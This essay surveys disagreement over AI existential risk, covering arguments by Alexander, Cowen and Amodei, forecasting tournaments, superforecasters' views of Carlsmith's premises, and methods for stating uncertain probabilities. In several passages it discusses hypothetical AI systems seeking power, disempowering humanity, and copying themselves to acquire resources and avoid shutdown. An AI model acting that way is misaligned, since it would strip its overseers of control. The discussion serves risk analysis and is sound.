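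In his reply, Alexander accuses Cowen of the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the inference that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. He compares AI to a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect from it, but that would not be a reason to relax. He then considers three ways to make Cowen's argument work.

One skeptical argument is that things very rarely kill all of humanity, so the probability should stay low without strong evidence. Alexander answers that the rate depends on the comparison. About a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture have failed to wipe out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But about a dozen times, he says, a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier human or prehuman one and wiped it out, which suggests a risk near 100%. The second comparison is questionable, because a species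 can disappear for reasons other than its successor. Still, the example shows that the choice of comparison must itself be justified. *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI Risk* uses history to support concern by comparing advanced AI to a weapon more powerful than any before it.

Cowen might instead mean that catastrophe is unlikely because it is only one of many possible futures. Alexander objects that the possibilities are not equally probable or equally specific, and that anyone could make a catastrophe look less likely by inventing more alternatives. If aliens were approaching Earth, for example, someone could suggest that they want to study us, buy uranium, or hand out gingerbread cookies for religious reasons.

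His own rule has a similar weakness. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. But "the aliens will kill us", "the aliens will trade with us" and "the aliens will ignore us" can't all be 50% likely, since at most one of them can be true.

#### Who has to prove what?

The third possibility is that people who predict catastrophe have the burden of proof, and until they meet it, everyone else can assume the risk is zero. Alexander compares this to what some doctors said early in the coronavirus pandemic, that there was no evidence the virus spread between people, when nobody had studied the question yet.

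A burden of proof is a rule for making decisions when the evidence is incomplete, and it usually reflects which mistake would be worse. Courts put it on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, while drug regulators put it on the company because a dangerous drug could harm many people. People can argue about which of these cases AI development should be treated like. But a jury can rightly acquit someone who is probably guilty, so a skeptic who relies on the burden of proof hasn't given a reason to think catastrophe is unlikely.

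### Amodei on tidy stories

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, distrusts the usual argument for AI catastrophe but still takes the danger seriously. He published his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called it a must-read, though more for its remedies than its warnings.

Amodei rejects a version of the instrumental convergence argument, which holds that AI systems learn to seek power because it helps with most of the tasks in their training. He says that people who believe this have mistaken a vague argument with "many hidden assumptions" for "definitive proof". He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" about these systems turn out to be wrong.

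This is a track-record argument, but a narrower one than Cowen's, because it is about theoretical predictions of how AI systems behave. Amodei's main example of a hidden assumption is that an AI system will single-mindedly pursue a narrow goal. But Anthropic's researchers have found that AI models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training text.

In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this a strawman. He says the argument doesn't make that assumption, because power is useful for complex sets of goals as well as simple ones. He also expects the complicated psychology of current models to matter less as models become more capable.

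A commenter under Mowshowitz's post disagreed with both him and Amodei. The commenter said Yudkowsky had openly argued that a superintelligence with a hundred simple goals would behave just as ruthlessly as one with a single goal. So in the commenter's view, Amodei had not invented the view he was criticizing, but he was wrong to call it a hidden assumption.

The commenter seems right. An assumption that nobody had noticed would give a skeptic reason to suspect others, but a claim that someone has argued for can be examined and given a probability like any other step. Amodei's evidence about current models should lower that probability somewhat, though we may not be able to infer much from it about far more capable ones.

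Amodei's criticism works best against people who say catastrophe is certain, because someone who puts the risk at 20% isn't claiming to have a proof. But he also denies that reasoning from first principles can show that misalignment is even probable.

Amodei then offers what he considers a more robust argument. AI models develop many strange, unintended behaviors, for many different reasons. Some will be coherent and persistent, and some of those will be destructive, perhaps eventually on a scale that threatens humanity. For example, a model might imitate the rebellious AIs in science fiction, or conclude that it is in a video game and must defeat all the other players. Amodei says people can see that the danger is real without knowing which of these behaviors will occur.

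This version doesn't depend on any one story, so refuting a single example barely weakens it. But it still has several steps, including the unstated one that nobody stops the system in time. Amodei gives no probabilities for them, so it is hard to tell how large he thinks the risk is.

He also has a reason to prefer the moderate version, because if the strongest pessimists are right, his company should stop building more powerful systems. He may still be right, but his warning about clean-sounding stories also applies to the story in which AI companies find every dangerous fault in testing and fix it before release.

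## What happened when skeptics examined the argument closely

Skeptics and worried experts barely changed their estimates of AI risk when they had weeks or months to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, found this twice, first in a large tournament and then in a small project for people who strongly disagreed. Both tested the belief, held by some people who worry about AI, that skeptics would change their minds if they studied the argument properly.

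### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups: experts on various threats to humanity, and superforecasters with good short-term records. Both groups had incentives to be accurate and to persuade others. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives each group's median forecasts about AI.

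| Event by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' median probability was about six times the superforecasters' for a catastrophe caused by AI and eight times for extinction. Neither group persuaded the other much. The experts also gave higher probabilities of extinction from nuclear weapons and biological threats, although the difference was largest for AI. Part of the gap may therefore come from how readily each group expects disasters of any kind, and better arguments about AI wouldn't remove that part.

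Critics doubted that the tournament had tested the argument properly. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly encountered the case for AI catastrophe before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb it while discussing and answering a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, a participant, admitted to being a poor advocate. After so much time among people who took AI seriously, McCluskey had almost forgotten that some intelligent people thought it was mostly hype, and wasn't ready to argue with them.

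### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues designed the second project partly to answer these criticisms. It ran in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them.

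The skeptics prepared by reading essays on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarized each other's views, then looked for questions that might change either person's mind. They also debated on an online forum, and most of the skeptics attended question-and-answer sessions with outside experts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

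| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Some people summarize the study with its starting medians, 25% against 0.1%, and others with its final medians, 20% against 0.12%. It isn't clear that the skeptics became more worried. Their median rose slightly but their mean fell, largely because their highest estimate dropped from 3% to 2%. Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

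Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the skeptics' arguments. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover", and the sixth gave no reason.

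Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse in which the world economy or population stayed extremely small for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that kept billions of people alive in a rich economy would not count. Many people would call that an existential catastrophe, so a broader definition might have produced higher estimates in both groups.

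The groups were closer on a less extreme outcome, but still far apart. The median skeptic gave a 1% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 32%. So they disagreed about how likely a catastrophe on this scale was, not just about whether it would leave a few survivors.

Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the gap either. Participants summarized each other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. The skeptics could still have given the arguments too little weight, but they seem to have understood what worried the others.

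Opponents often keep much the same beliefs after an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars described a change in their own or their opponent's beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those scholars could run an experiment to help settle their dispute, but nobody can run one on what AI will do by 2100.

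#### What would change their minds

Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions, usually with an answer by 2030, that would change someone's estimate of the risk by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for the cruxes with the largest *expected* effect, which depends on both how much an answer would change someone's estimate and how likely they think that answer is. An event that would change estimates a lot therefore ranks low if hardly anyone expects it.

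They give an example of a useful crux for a skeptic who starts at 1%. The skeptic thinks the event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, their estimate falls to 0.41%. The weighted average is still 1%:

0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% = 1.0%

A skeptic who expected their estimate to rise on average should already have a higher one. Even after the worrying answer, the skeptic's estimate would be far below the 20% or 25% typical of the concerned group.

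One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. The skeptics would become more worried if this happened, because they wanted to see the danger demonstrated, and the concerned group would become less worried if it didn't, because several more years of progress would have passed without such abilities appearing. But based on the participants' own forecasts, learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

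The two groups mostly had different cruxes. The concerned group's best ones were about alignment, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Success in alignment research might therefore reassure the concerned group without changing the skeptics' views. AI's near-term economic effects and its progress on many kinds of task were not strong cruxes, although people often argue about them.

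Members of each group also said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a trusted peer's change of mind would signal surprising new evidence. This is sensible for any one person, but if everyone waits for the others, the group may be slow to respond.

#### Agreement over a thousand years

Both groups expected very capable AI this century. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed widely about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Some skeptics argued that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that many small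 tasks would still require people.

The two groups nearly agreed about the risk over the next thousand years. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make human well-being very low in that time, and the median concerned participant gave 40%.

The question included milder outcomes as well as a longer period, so timing may not have been their only disagreement. The format may also have inflated the totals. The question listed several mutually exclusive outcomes, and Tetlock's experts gave such lists probabilities that added up to far more than 100%. Even so, 30% is far higher than 0.12%. Many of the skeptics considered the risk worryingly high, and one said they would consider even 1% a high risk.

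A deadline in effect adds a step to the argument. For a catastrophe to happen by 2100, all the other steps have to happen by then. Someone who finds each step believable can still doubt that the whole sequence will fit into a few decades. Such a skeptic should object to the date, and an author who wants to persuade them should explain why the steps would follow one another quickly.

Some of the disagreement extended beyond AI. The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group, like Scott Alexander in his reply to Cowen, started from how often the arrival of a more intelligent species has been fatal for others, such as large mammals on most continents. Concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The skeptics tended to doubt that such arguments help predict the future, and a stronger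 defense of each step would not have answered that doubt.

The study included only 22 people, and the organizers picked them because they disagreed and could discuss their disagreement constructively, so other skeptics might react differently. The study also can't show which group is right, since most research on forecasting skill covers predictions no more than two years ahead. Many participants warned against taking their long-term numbers too seriously.

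### The steps that superforecasters reject

A separate project in 2023 gives a better idea of where in the argument skeptics start to disagree. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and estimate the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith then worked, paid for this project too.

| Premise | Superforecasters' median | Product so far |
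|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 58% | 42% |
| Power-Seeking | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters found the first half of the argument more convincing than Carlsmith did. Their figures for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his result, but their figures for the last three multiply to only 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his. They mostly accepted that people will be able to build powerful AI systems, will want to, and may well find them hard to align. They mainly doubted that misaligned systems that had done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower nearly all of humanity. More evidence that alignment is difficult would do little to reduce this doubt.

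The 40% for Catastrophe may partly reflect hope for a good future without human control. For anyone who counts a permanent loss of control as an existential catastrophe by definition, the 40% becomes 100%, which raises the product from 0.2% to 0.5%.

The superforecasters' median for the whole argument was 1%, about five times the product of their six medians. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the medians of a group's answers don't have to multiply to the median of its members' products. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises:

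| Forecaster | First premise | Second premise | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| B | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 9% |

The medians of the two premises multiply to 4%, but the median product is 9%. The same thing can happen when superforecasters doubt different steps. Some may also have felt that the product of their own figures was too low. They knew about the multiple-stage fallacy criticism because Good Judgment had asked them about it.

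The superforecasters also answered broader questions, giving a 40% chance that AGI would arrive by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, compared with 1% for Carlsmith's argument.

The two numbers can both be right, because the 1% covers only the period to 2070, while the 2.4% covers another 130 years and includes catastrophes that happen without one of Carlsmith's premises. But critics of long lists of stages would also expect a higher estimate when there are fewer steps. We can't tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from the dates and how much from the format. A superforecaster's "1%" applies to one narrow question, and the same person may give a higher number for a similar one.

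Carlsmith did not move far toward the superforecasters. He hadn't found their written arguments very persuasive, and he wasn't sure how much weight to give their numbers on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. He had also allowed for many thoughtful people thinking the risk is lower than he does. Much as the superforecasters had done with the experts in the tournament, he gave the other side's numbers little weight without reasons he found convincing.

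### The premises behind a public disagreement

Koçak and colleagues looked for the sources of disagreement in what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. They paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of these pairs, compared with 37% for conclusions about jobs and 26% for conclusions about human relationships. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect, and seldom about current facts. Values played a smaller part than in the debate about relationships.

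One pair is Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist. Both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulative AI systems much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to making the most complex program ever written bug-free and keeping it that way for a century or more.

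LeCun's and Yampolskiy's conclusions may conflict less than they seem to. LeCun says the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy says nobody can guarantee safety forever. A person could believe both, just as someone can think flying is safe enough and that no airline can guarantee it will never have a crash.

Speakers left about a third of their causal premises unspoken, but only about 5% of their forecasts. A skeptic may therefore hear a prediction that AI will escape human control without hearing the causal premise they would most want to question. This finding relies on language models to identify what speakers left out, though two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers. The reasons guests give on a podcast also may not be the ones that convinced them.

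### Newcomers and experts at a public talk

The views of people new to the argument seem much easier to change. In March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard about his and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's views changed. Soares talked for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. The audience then asked questions.

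About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, choosing from seven ranges. The average rose from about 50% to 57%. Most people gave the same answer both times, but 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down | Average change |
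|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

(One other attendee had heard nothing about the subject before, and also moved up.)

The more familiar people were with the argument, the less their views changed. This makes sense if the experts had heard most of it before. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may also have been better able to appreciate a counterargument from the discussion, for example that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. But only two experts became less convinced, too few to show that experts generally do.

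The study provides much less evidence about skeptics. The attendees chose a talk with an alarming title, and they already put the risk at about 50% on average. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The self-described experts at the talk started out about as worried as everyone else there, so the fact that their estimates didn't change is not evidence that experts reject the argument. The lowest possible answer was "under 5%", so a skeptic whose estimate rose thirtyfold, from 0.1% to 3%, would have given the same answer both times.

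To answer the question, people also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. A skeptic who expects governments to step in after the first serious damage might give a high number under that assumption and a low one without it.

Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and some attendees may have felt pressure to give the answers he wanted, although the survey was anonymous. There was no comparison event where an equally practiced speaker argued that the risk is low, so it is impossible to tell how much of the response was due to this particular argument and how much to newcomers' willingness to follow any capable speaker.

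### Do events persuade skeptics more than arguments?

The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration said demonstrations of danger would persuade them more than theory would. AI has since advanced faster than superforecasters expected, which partly tests whether events change the skeptics' minds.

*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a 2025 follow-up to the tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to have known answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had put the chance of this at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%.

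Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all the questions, and a participant's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so the result doesn't show that the experts are probably right about extinction too. A person might badly underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone. But the result weakens one reason for trusting superforecasters over experts, because the superforecasters' good general record did not help them foresee progress in AI.

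#### Expecting more from AI

Superforecasters have raised their forecasts of AI's impact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in mid-2025 and again about nine months later. They predicted AI's importance by 2040 on a scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 means a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap between them.

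The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, as one would expect if recent progress had surprised them more. But they may also have heard new arguments during those nine months, and the survey can't separate the two influences. A larger impact also isn't necessarily a bad one. In the same survey, 70% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts.

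The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June of that year that asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The median expert gave a 2% chance if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if it could by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These experts thought faster progress meant more danger, but still considered such a catastrophe unlikely. Their forecasts concern hypothetical scenarios, and they might feel differently if they were living in one.

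Superforecasters do expect AI to cause serious accidents. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, higher than the experts' 62%. This fits their answers about Carlsmith's premises, where they most doubted the step from serious damage to a permanent loss of power. A disaster of this size would therefore not surprise most of them and shouldn't change their minds much about extinction. They might learn more from how governments responded to it.

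#### A change of mind about progress

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in public in late 2026. Earlier that year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he points out that for the previous year and a half he had been one of the main people arguing that AI models lack basic learning abilities.

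Patel credits both events and arguments. He had spent three months debating the question, and he had watched AI go from struggling with high school competitions to solving one of the famous Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. To reach his conclusion from the results in mathematics, he also needed an argument that AI research is like the kind of mathematics AI does best, because both reward persistence and connecting ideas from different areas. Someone who rejected that comparison could accept all the results and keep their old forecast.

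Patel changed his mind about how fast AI will improve, which is a separate question from whether that leads to catastrophe. The difference became clear when he interviewed two researchers for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Ege Erdil put the chance of an explosive acceleration in AI within about three years at 10–20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Patel thought they agreed on more than he had expected. But they also disagreed about how well very powerful AI systems would treat people, and about whether the fact that current models mostly seem nice tells us much, so they could agree on dates and still disagree widely about the danger.

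Kokotajlo also corrected Patel's description of him as someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. He claimed that misaligned AI systems will probably be in control within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially. A skeptic who prepared to argue against Patel's version would not have addressed Kokotajlo's claim.

#### Why the same event can leave people far apart

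People can learn the same thing from an event only if they agree about what it means. METR (2025) reports significant disagreement over what to conclude from measurements of AI's ability to do AI research. Some people think automating this research would transform the economy, and others doubt it.

Even people who interpret an event the same way may not end up much closer. Suppose a test result is five times as likely if AI will cause an existential catastrophe as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, a skeptic who starts at 0.12% should move to about 0.6%, and a concerned person who starts at 20% should move to about 56%. Both have responded correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 55.

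To move the skeptic from 0.12% to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. Hardly any single event could be that informative, but three independent events would be enough if each were six times as likely. So a skeptic who is barely moved by one alarming result isn't necessarily being stubborn, but it is a mistake to start again from 0.12% after each new result.

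## Putting numbers on a risk that cannot be measured

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count. A skeptic's 0.12% and a concerned researcher's 20% are both judgments expressed as numbers. Anyone who writes about the risk has to choose between a single number, a range, a word such as "unlikely", or something more elaborate.

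### The case for and against one number

The main advantage of a single P(doom) is clarity. Two people can agree that the risk is "serious" without noticing that one means 2% and the other 60%. If they give numbers, they can see how far apart they are and look for the step they disagree on. Numbers also make inconsistencies easier to catch. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance but "extinction or a permanent loss of control" only 5% has made a mistake, because the second includes the first.

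The main objection is false precision. An estimate of 5% can suggest that the forecaster has ruled out 2% and 15%, but Carlsmith's low-end and high-end guesses came to about 0.1% and 40%.

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5% and another puts it at 0.1%. Waiting won't settle who was right unless the catastrophe happens. If 2100 arrives without one, the first forecaster had given that outcome a 95% chance and the second had given it 99.9%. By Bayes' rule, someone who began equally confident in the two forecasts should end up only 51% confident in the lower one.

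Rounding an estimate or giving a range reduces false precision. People who refuse to give a number still make a judgment about the risk. A government that spends nothing on preventing AI catastrophe is acting as though the risk is very small or prevention is hopeless, even if no official has written down a figure.

### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn proposes using two other measures alongside probability. The mathematics comes from a theory of evidence that Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book. Lohn works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University.

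Lohn objects that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. A person rolling an ordinary die knows what is on every side and is unsure only which one will come up. With AI, most of the uncertainty is about what is on the sides.

Suppose someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three sides are still hidden. Lohn gives three reasonable numbers for the next roll:

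- **Belief** is the strength of the evidence for a star. It is 1/6, because only one side definitely has a star.
- **Plausibility** is what remains after subtracting the evidence against a star. It is 4/6, because two sides definitely don't have one.
- **Probability** might be 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

Lohn records this state of knowledge as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is

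C / (C + N)

Now suppose that Ana and Ben both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%, but for different reasons.

| | [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Ben | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

Ana and Ben both put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, and someone who hears only that number can't tell their views apart. Ana thinks she knows everything relevant and that the outcome is like a spin of a wheel with one bad section in four. Ben thinks he knows almost nothing, and the little evidence he has is three to one against catastrophe.

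It is less clear that Ben should say 25%. If he found a little more evidence for catastrophe, so that C rose from 0.001 to 0.002 and ignorance fell by the same amount, his Belief would still be tiny but his probability would jump to 40%. Lohn also notes that the formula in effect treats ignorance as a starting probability of 50%. Many skeptics would start far lower. If Ben started at 1% and treated his evidence as three to one against, Bayes' rule would give him about 0.3%.

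The formula gives an even stranger answer for a person who has some evidence for catastrophe and none against it. If their state of mind is [0.25, 0, 0.75], for example, their probability comes out at 100%. Lohn suggests that some people who say "25%" may have this state of mind and be reporting their Belief rather than their probability.

#### Locating a disagreement

Belief and Plausibility could help show what two groups disagree about. The skeptics and concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration started with probabilities about 250 times apart, but Lohn points out that they could in theory have had the same Belief. Skeptics at [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] would give a probability of 0.1%, and concerned people at [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would give 25%. They would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it. Nobody asked the participants questions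 that would reveal this, but Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs did differ.

Combining several people's answers is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and they judged independently. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe. Their combined Belief is the chance that at least one of them is right:

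1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32

If each expert puts the rest of their weight on no catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20, or 0.03, and on its absence with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. One standard method counts the conflict as ignorance, which leaves a Belief of 3%. Another discards the conflict and rescales the other weights, which gives 4.2%. The combined Belief can be 32% or 3%, depending on what the experts meant by the weight they didn't assign to catastrophe.

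Lohn acknowledges that having several methods with different results is an important shortcoming, and that people have had less practice estimating Belief than probability. But the practical recommendation is only that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, and also ask separately how strong the evidence is for the outcome and against it. Those questions are useful even to someone who never calculates a Belief.

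### Decisions still need a probability

Suppose a safeguard is worth adopting if the chance of catastrophe is above 10%. Ana's numbers are all 25%, so she should support it. Ben's Belief is far below 10% and his Plausibility is far above it, so he can't decide from these numbers alone. If he always acted on Plausibility, he would have to guard against every disaster that people know very little about, but if he always acted on Belief, he would ignore every new danger until strong evidence arrived. To follow a rule between these extremes, he has to decide how much weight to give the unknown part, which amounts to choosing a probability.

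The objection is right about choices people have to make now, but Ben's ignorance matters more if he can investigate first. Ana expects to learn nothing, but Ben might find evidence that moves him close to 0% or 100%, so he should be willing to pay more for research.

People can also express this with ordinary probabilities if they say how far new evidence would move their estimate, as in Rosenberg and colleagues' example of a useful crux. That gives a number to act on and some idea of how firm it is.

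### A distribution for each step

Another way to avoid false precision is to replace the single probability for each step with a distribution, a range of possible values and how likely each one is. Alex Bates did this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest.

Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probabilities of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming that someone builds AGI. A computer picked one answer to each question at random, usually from different people, and multiplied the six, repeating this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method to study why humans have seen no sign of aliens.

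Multiplying the typical answer to each question gave an 18.7% risk. But about half of the 5,000 simulated risks were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. Bates's headline figure, a kind of average called the geometric mean, was 1.6%.

Many of the results are low because one low answer makes the product small, and even an answer of 100% cannot raise it. Four answers of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% multiply to 1.3%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

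#### Which average?

The 1.6% is not the overall probability of catastrophe. Suppose a hiker has to cross one of two identical-looking bridges, one with a 1% chance of collapsing and the other with a 50% chance. If the hiker picks at random, the chance of being on a bridge that collapses is 25.5%, the ordinary average of the two. Bates's method of averaging would give about 9%.

If 5% of the simulated risks in the survey results are at least 50%, those cases alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, so it can't be 1.6%. The ordinary average of the simulated risks was about 9.7%.

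Using distributions didn't lower the estimate, either. When a computer draws each step's value independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. Multiplying the ordinary average answers to the six questions also gives about 9.7%. Bates's 18.7% was higher because it used the geometric mean of the odds for each question, which gives extra weight to answers near 0% or 100%. This raised the averages for the separate questions, where most answers were high, and lowered the average of the simulated products, most of which were low. Much of the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from the averaging method.

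Bates accepted that people could reasonably argue about which average to use and said the spread of results mattered more than any summary of it.

#### What the spread represents

Picking answers from different people also treats the steps as unrelated, which *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* lists among its weaknesses. If the people who worry most about one step also worry most about the others, mixing their answers makes the average risk too low.

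The simulations also show how much 42 people disagreed, which isn't the same as how much the risk varies between possible worlds. If every respondent answered 50% because they had no idea, the simulated risks would all be identical. A few unusual respondents can also change the result a lot. When Bates removed the most extreme low answers, the headline figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

The results also depend on which steps are listed. The same method would have produced many worlds that looked doomed if it had started with a list of what must go right for humanity to survive, like Soares's.

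The approach is still useful for identifying which steps deserve more research. In Bates's survey, the 14 self-described experts gave a 76% chance that a misbehaving AI would go on to disempower humanity, compared with 57% for all respondents. The two groups mostly agreed about the other steps. Superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report also had their strongest doubts about disempowerment. Research on whether people could contain such a system may therefore do more to narrow the disagreement than further research on whether anyone will build one.

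### How people react to ranges

Experts sometimes avoid giving a range because they worry that people will trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, which found that ranges do little harm to trust. For example, some participants read that 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

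Across the four online experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had no reliable effect on trust in its source. The vague statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in the source by 0.21. In the fifth experiment, readers of a real BBC News article saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, with or without the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The range did not significantly change trust in the number or in the statisticians.

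A larger study found much the same. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague statement lowered trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

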